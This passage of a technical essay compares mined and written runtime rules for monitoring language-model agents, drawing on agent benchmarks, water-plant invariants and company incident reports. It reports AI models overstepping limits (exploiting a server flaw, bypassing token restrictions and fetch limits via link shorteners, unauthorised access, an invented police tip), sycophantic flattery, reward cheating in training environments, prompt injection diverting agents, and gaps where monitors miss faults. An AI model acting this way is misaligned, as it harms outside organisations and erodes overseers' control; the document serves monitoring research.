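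For these tests, the software generated the rules, including the order and number of calls, from a single correct trace per task. This very simple kind of mining works only because each task has one correct procedure. For a refund agent, it would cause the same false alarms as Mohammadi's exact-sequence rule.

### When the trace contains no approvals

A sensible written rule can still fail if the trace lacks what the rule refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. The runs come from AgentDojo, where text planted in emails or files is meant to divert an agent from its task, and from STAC, where harmless-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful one. Each of the five rules requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment, deletion or export.

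The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of those in STAC. But they also flagged 36 of 123 normal AgentDojo runs (29.3%), because an AgentDojo user sends a single message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of normal runs.

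A more detailed trace allows a better rule. AgentDojo records who receives a payment, so the study replaced the approval rule for banking payments with "the payee has appeared in the account's earlier records". This reduced the share of normal runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 79% to 70%. An attacker can try to plant text that looks like an account record, but the attempts in the study failed when the rule accepted only the results of lookups that the agent made itself.

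A strict miner would have dropped the payee rule, because 24% of normal runs break it. The rule needs a precondition for new payees, such as a confirmation from the user, but AgentDojo has no record of one.

Other logs do contain approvals. In τ-bench, the policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives explicit permission before the agent does so. An approval rule would be meaningful there, but τ-bench has no attacks to test it on.

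The study's software also made errors when converting logs to features. Its first version recognised approvals partly by the letters "ack", which also occur in the names of tools for Slack, a messaging service. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of normal runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

### Mined against written rules

None of these studies compares mined and written rules on the same agent at the same false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues come closest, because they also checked five written rules on τ²-Bench, covering matters such as order status, stock and refund destinations. The written rules flagged 19 of 94 failed retail runs (20%) and 21 of 265 successful ones (8%), whereas PrefixGuard caught at least 86% of failed runs at false alarm rates of 11% to 13%.

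That doesn't make the learned detector better. The written rules cover only five kinds of breach, which Huang and colleagues chose after inspecting failed runs. The two sets of runs also differ, since PrefixGuard's test set includes airline and telecom tasks. Most importantly, the 21 flagged successes contain real violations and are not false alarms. Huang and colleagues confirmed each violation in the original trace, and in five of these runs the shop's software had allowed the forbidden action. PrefixGuard's training labels count all such runs as successes, so the network learns to treat them as acceptable.

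The AgentPex results show more directly which rules a miner would lose. These are the violations that its judges counted in about 140 runs of each model:

| Written rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message to the customer alongside a tool call | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Only one tool call at a time | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Authenticate the customer before changing the account | 0 | 0 | 7 |

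A strict miner would drop the authentication rule, probably the most important one for security, if it used o4-mini's runs. It could find that rule in the runs of either of the other two models, so an operator might mine one model's traces to monitor another. However, the miner would also turn harmless patterns in the first model's behavior into rules, and the second model would trigger false alarms whenever it behaved differently.

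Written rules can miss violations that mined rules catch. A clinic's instructions are unlikely to list every symptom each department treats, so a rule extracted from them may not flag psychiatry as the wrong department for a patient with back pain. TraceAegis learned such connections from normal runs and, with DeepSeek-V3, caught 148 of 150 runs that broke them.

The methods differ in what they need and in what they are likely to miss:

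| Method | Source | Labelled failures | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | normal traces | not needed | faults that are already in the traces |
| TriCEGAR | traces and a definition of failure | not needed | a rare choice of tool with an ordinary result |
| PrefixGuard | traces with outcomes | needed | violations in runs that end well |
| SPADE | edits to the prompt | needed for selection | faults that no developer has noticed |
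| AgentPex | prompt, tool descriptions and task | not needed | requirements that nobody wrote down |
| AgentLTL | handwritten rules or a reference trace | not needed | requirements outside the rules or the reference |

The data for a fair comparison of mined and written rules already exist. τ²-Bench has written policies, and Huang and colleagues collected 10,832 runs from it. A researcher could mine rules from some of the runs, extract others from the policies, and calibrate each set as a single detector with a false alarm rate of 1%. The calibration runs would have to follow the policy as well as succeed. Otherwise, real violations found by the written rules would count as false alarms.

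## Evidence from systems in use

Companies have run inferred checks in production for years, but mostly on the data tables that feed models rather than on the models' behavior. Rules mined from industrial plants are a closer parallel to runtime specifications for models because they describe how a system behaves over time. The public record on deployed language models consists largely of companies' own incident reports, from which one can only infer what a mined rule would have caught.

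### Schemas for training data

A model that retrains every day can silently get worse if a column in its data changes format. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) describes Google's safeguard, a schema that lists the columns a table should have, the type of each column and the values it may contain. Software infers a first version from existing data, and an engineer revises it. When new data violate the schema, the engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong. This is the same procedure as mining invariants for a monitor, with very simple templates, and the engineer's revision adds knowledge of what the data should look like.

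Hundreds of product teams at Google use the system. Like the public runs of SPADE, this is evidence of demand and not of accuracy.

Song and He (2021), in *Auto-Validate*, ran Google's public tool, TFDV, on text columns from Microsoft's production data without revising the rules it inferred. The rules raised false alarms on more than 90% of the columns. For text, TFDV lists the values it has seen and rejects all others, so a rule inferred from a column of dates in March 2019 rejects 1 April. Amazon's tool Deequ, which also considers how often values occur, raised false alarms on more than 20% of columns. TFDV's documentation strongly advises developers to review the inferred rules, so the 90% figure shows how much work the tool leaves to them rather than how many alarms Google's teams receive.

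### Borrowing evidence from other columns

Auto-Validate infers a pattern for a column of data, such as "three letters, two digits, four digits" for dates. Choosing the pattern is hard because about 3.3 billion patterns can fit a single column of dates and times. A pattern that is too narrow raises false alarms, and one that is too broad misses errors.

Suppose a column contains only times between 9:07 and 9:08 in the morning. Nothing in it shows whether "AM" is a fixed part of the format. Auto-Validate therefore looks at other columns with similar values. In Song and He's example, one of these runs from 9:12 AM to 12:21 PM and has 12 values:

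| Candidate pattern | Values in the other column that break it |
|---|---|
| hour of any length, then "AM" | 2 of 12 |
| one-digit hour, then any two letters | 8 of 12 |
| hour of any length, then any two letters | 0 of 12 |

Auto-Validate estimates a pattern's false alarm rate for a column as the share of the column's values that break the pattern. It then averages this rate over every column that contains at least one matching value. If 4,800 of 5,000 such columns fit the pattern perfectly and 1% of the values in each of the other 200 break it, the estimate is 0.04%. The tool chooses the pattern with the lowest estimate, if that estimate is below a limit, such as 0.1%, and the pattern occurs in enough columns, such as 100. It excludes the pattern that accepts everything.

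The estimate assumes that each column holds one kind of value, so it treats exceptions as evidence that the pattern is too narrow, not that the data are wrong. An error that is common across the company's tables would therefore become part of the accepted pattern. Broad patterns also miss some changes. For example, the pattern "two letters, a hyphen, two letters" rejects the invalid language code "en-99" but accepts a switch from "en-us" to "en-US", which can break software that expects lower case.

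Auto-Validate can also tolerate a few exceptions, which a strict miner can't. If 0.1% of the old values broke the pattern and 0.11% of the new ones do, it raises no alarm, but if 5% of the new ones do, a statistical test detects the difference. A shop could use the same test for a property such as "the reply gives the order number", which holds in 98% of replies.

Song and He tested the tool on 1,000 of Microsoft's columns. They excluded 429, many of which contained ordinary language, because no pattern-based method could produce a useful pattern for them. On the other 571, they report a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.88. Precision here is the share of columns that raised no false alarm, so 4% raised one. At that rate, checking a million columns would produce 40,000 false alarms.

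Song and He measured recall on an easy kind of fault. They applied each column's rule to the values of the other columns, as if someone had swapped them, and counted how often it raised an alarm. The rules would miss a wrong date in the right format. The test for false alarms was short. The tool learned from about the first 100 values of a column and then checked the next 900, so the test doesn't show how the patterns hold up over months. A Microsoft product now includes part of the technology, but as a feature that labels columns.

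*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), later work at another large technology company, also focused on precision. It reports that its method was on average 2.1 times as precise as an earlier one. The ratio alone doesn't show whether engineers would trust the alarms, because doubling a precision of 5% would still leave nine out of ten alarms false.

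This evidence applies only indirectly to deployed models, because the checks inspect data before training and never a model's decisions. The checks would suit the refund agent's tool arguments, such as order numbers and timestamps, but not its replies. A single shop lacks the millions of similar columns needed for the estimates, but a company that runs agents for thousands of shops might have them.

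### Rules from two water plants

Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, mined rules from two small but fully working plants at a university in Singapore, one that distributes water and one that treats it. Software recorded every sensor, pump and valve once a second. The distribution plant ran normally for 14 days. The researchers used 12 of those days for mining and two for choosing the miner's settings. During two more days, they staged 15 types of attack, such as making a tank overflow. The treatment plant ran normally for seven days and then for four more with 36 types of attack.

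The miner first turns readings into conditions. For each event, such as a pump switching on, it looks for the sensor value that triggers the event, to use as a threshold. It also groups the changes in each sensor's readings into typical rates, such as "filling" and "draining". It then searches for rules of the form "whenever X holds, Y holds", such as "when pump 2 is off, pumps 4 and 6 are off", that are true for every second of the recording.

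To remove coincidences, the miner keeps a rule only if its conditions occur together often enough, both as a share of all seconds and relative to the rarest condition in the rule. Feng and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most rules while keeping false alarms on the two held-out days below a target of 0.01% (strict) or 0.1% (loose). They compared the results with rules that engineers had derived from the plants' designs:

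| Plant and source of the rules | Rules | Attack seconds flagged | Attack types detected | Normal seconds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, engineers | 22 | 46% | 14 of 15 | 0.60% |
| Distribution, mined (strict) | 3,259 | 41% | 14 of 15 | 0.02% |
| Distribution, mined (loose) | 45,847 | 47% | 15 of 15 | 0.21% |
| Treatment, engineers | 38 | 76% | 18 of 36 | 0.51% |
| Treatment, mined (strict) | 5,805 | 71% | 19 of 36 | 0.03% |
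| Treatment, mined (loose) | 17,737 | 79% | 33 of 36 | 0.12% |

In both plants, the loose mined rules caught more than the engineers' rules, with fewer false alarms. No one has yet compared mined and written rules this way for language model agents. A neural network that predicted the next sensor readings did much worse under the strict target, flagging 12% of attack seconds in one plant and 7% in the other.

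The mined rules succeeded partly because they allow for noisy sensors. The engineers' rule that a certain valve is off whenever the tank level is below 60 raised 55 false alarms. The mined version, with a threshold of 59.04, raised none. Mined rules also related distant parts of a plant to each other, which the engineers' rules did not.

However, the detection counts are generous. An attack type counts as detected if the rules flag a larger share of its seconds than of normal seconds, even if that share is very small. The false alarm rates are per second, so the distribution plant would have about 17 flagged seconds on a normal day at 0.02%, and about 180 at 0.21%. An operator would see fewer separate alarms if the flagged seconds came in clusters. The actual rates were up to three times the targets, which is unsurprising because Feng and colleagues tried dozens of settings on the same two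 days and kept those that produced the most rules within the target.

The treatment plant also shows the drawback of keeping only rules about common situations. The strict and loose settings differed only in how common a situation had to be, with the strict setting requiring 32% of all seconds and the loose setting 8%. The rules about situations between these limits account for the 14 additional attack types. If a shop pays 10% of its refunds to gift cards, a miner with the strict setting would produce no rules about gift card refunds.

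A plant's rules have a more durable basis than an agent's. Umer, Mathur and colleagues (2017) explain in *Integrating Design and Data Centric Approaches to Generate Invariants* that a plant's rules govern the physical and chemical behaviour of its process. For example, a tank's level rises only if more water flows in than out, whatever software the plant runs. A refund agent asks for confirmation because its training and prompt make that likely, so an update to either can suddenly end this behaviour.

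Some mined rules, though, depend on how a plant is set up rather than on physics. The rule about the three pumps reflects how someone programmed the controllers, and a recalibrated sensor could break the threshold of 59.04. *SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, makes plant invariants depend on the controller's current state, much as TrainCheck adds preconditions. Feng and colleagues warn that traces covering only part of a plant's operation can lead to many false alarms. Their test days used the same plant and the same kind of daily demand as the mining days, so the low false-alarm rates are little evidence of how the rules would hold up in another season.

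### Three serving faults at Anthropic

The incidents below involve real language models, but the claims about which mined rules would have failed are inferred from the companies' descriptions, not tested.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's replies between August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third made the system choose lower-quality output more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. On 12 September, more than a month after the decline began, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified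 the causes and deployed mitigations. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* notes that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults.

The stray characters are the easiest case. If the log recorded the writing system of each message, a miner would probably find the rule that English questions get answers in Latin letters, and the fault would break it immediately. The rule would need a precondition, because it would raise a false alarm whenever a customer asked for a translation into Thai. Features such as valid format, tool names and the order of calls could all have stayed normal during the fault.

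Anthropic could have the routing bug caught by mining a rule about which requests go to which group of servers. A misrouted request would violate the rule even if the reply looked fine. A shop that uses Claude over the internet can't see which servers handle its requests, and without that information the bug is hard to detect from the average rate of bad replies. At its peak, the bug affected 16% of one model's requests, but suppose that it affects only 1%, and that 10% of those replies are bad instead of the usual 5%. The overall rate of bad replies then rises only from 5% to 5.05%. It would take about 1.7 million labelled replies for this increase to reach three standard errors, compared with about 170 replies if all of them came from the affected servers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server tended to return to it, so some users had a much worse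 experience than the average suggests.

The third bug might have broken a rule such as "at a temperature of zero, the chosen token has the highest score". But if the faulty code also produced the logged scores, the chosen token would still have the highest logged score, and the check would miss the bug. The check needs scores from an independent calculation, like the outside references in Plumbline.

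### A model that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests before launch had generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

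Most mined rules would probably have held after the update, because flattery doesn't make a reply malformed or change the order of tool calls. A lower limit on the share of replies with a thumbs-up would have held too, because the update pleased people. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the training signals and thinks this probably contributed to the flattery. Approval might have exceeded an upper limit, but an operator could easily have dismissed that alarm.

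A better feature would have been a judge's answer, on a fixed set of probes, to "Does the reply endorse a false or harmful claim?" The rate of "yes" answers would probably have risen. But someone has to think of sycophancy before they can record it, and OpenAI had no such test in its launch process. It did have a written specification that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and turning that rule into a check would have been more direct than mining the behaviour of earlier versions, which may already have been somewhat sycophantic.

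### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, some of it on websites of US government agencies. The runs were tests and internal work, not customers' conversations, but the agents used real tools on real sites. Tool calls are easier to check than prose, so these cases suit mined rules better than sycophancy does. The last two columns are again inference:

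| What Claude did | Rule that might have failed | Features that could look normal |
|---|---|---|
| exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | request arguments follow their usual pattern | tool name, argument type |
| submitted a sensitive form when it should not have | the agent sends no data to outside sites | every field filled in correctly |
| worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee | every access token comes from the task's instructions | a successful request with a valid token |
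| used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | the requested site appears in the task or in earlier results | tool name, a valid web address |

Whether a miner finds these rules depends on the traces. If some ordinary tasks involve filling in forms, a strict miner drops the rule against sending data. A replacement rule would have to separate appropriate forms from sensitive ones, and no simple feature captures that difference. One case reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) was an invented tip to the police, and the data in an invented tip can look just like the data in a real one.

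The mining traces may already contain the link-shortener workaround, which would remove the rule about requested sites. Anthropic cut web access for all its internal tests, which avoids the problem without mining but rules out tests that need the live web.

### How many alarms, and who reads them

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for more incidents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

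The first stage looked for internet access, and many flagged transcripts may really have involved it, so the 1.9% isn't a false alarm rate. The search also covered old records rather than live activity. At three minutes each, people would need 460,000 hours to read 9.2 million transcripts, so a first filter this broad is practical only if software does the second reading.

Live monitors sometimes have to act immediately. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it raises an alarm, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each false alarm therefore wastes a whole run and someone's attention. Anthropic doesn't give the classifier's false alarm rate.

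The same report has some direct evidence on how people handle flags. Automated monitors at Anthropic check training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, for faults such as rewards the model can earn by cheating. A person has to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 faults were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, the company froze changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

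These monitors inspect training tasks, not a deployed model's runs, and Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed or whether overwork was the cause. But the finding matters to anyone who counts dismissals as false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 alarms are real, and reviewers dismiss ten of those along with the 60 false ones. The operator would then count 70 false alarms instead of 60. If the operator then deletes the rules with the most dismissals, some good rules will be deleted too. A second person should recheck a random sample of dismissed alarms before anyone uses them to tune the monitor.

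### Faults that nobody counts

The three incidents above are known because users complained or the company looked for faults. The reports leave out faults that nobody noticed and most of those that a monitor stopped, so they can't show what share of faults monitoring catches.

Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents but missed a fourth. The automated search for runs with internet access had overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth incident, so they were never scanned, and even a perfect detector would have missed it. The company discovered the gap only while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The larger scan closed that gap, but its second stage used Claude to judge other Claude models, and they may miss the same faults.

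Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details of the October cases, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from testing whether a particular rule would have worked. A company that reports more incidents also doesn't necessarily have worse models, because one that searches 481 million transcripts will find things that others don't look for.

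Even a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm gives only a weak upper limit on the rate of rare faults among them. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag and found no fault. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 470,000 faulty transcripts.
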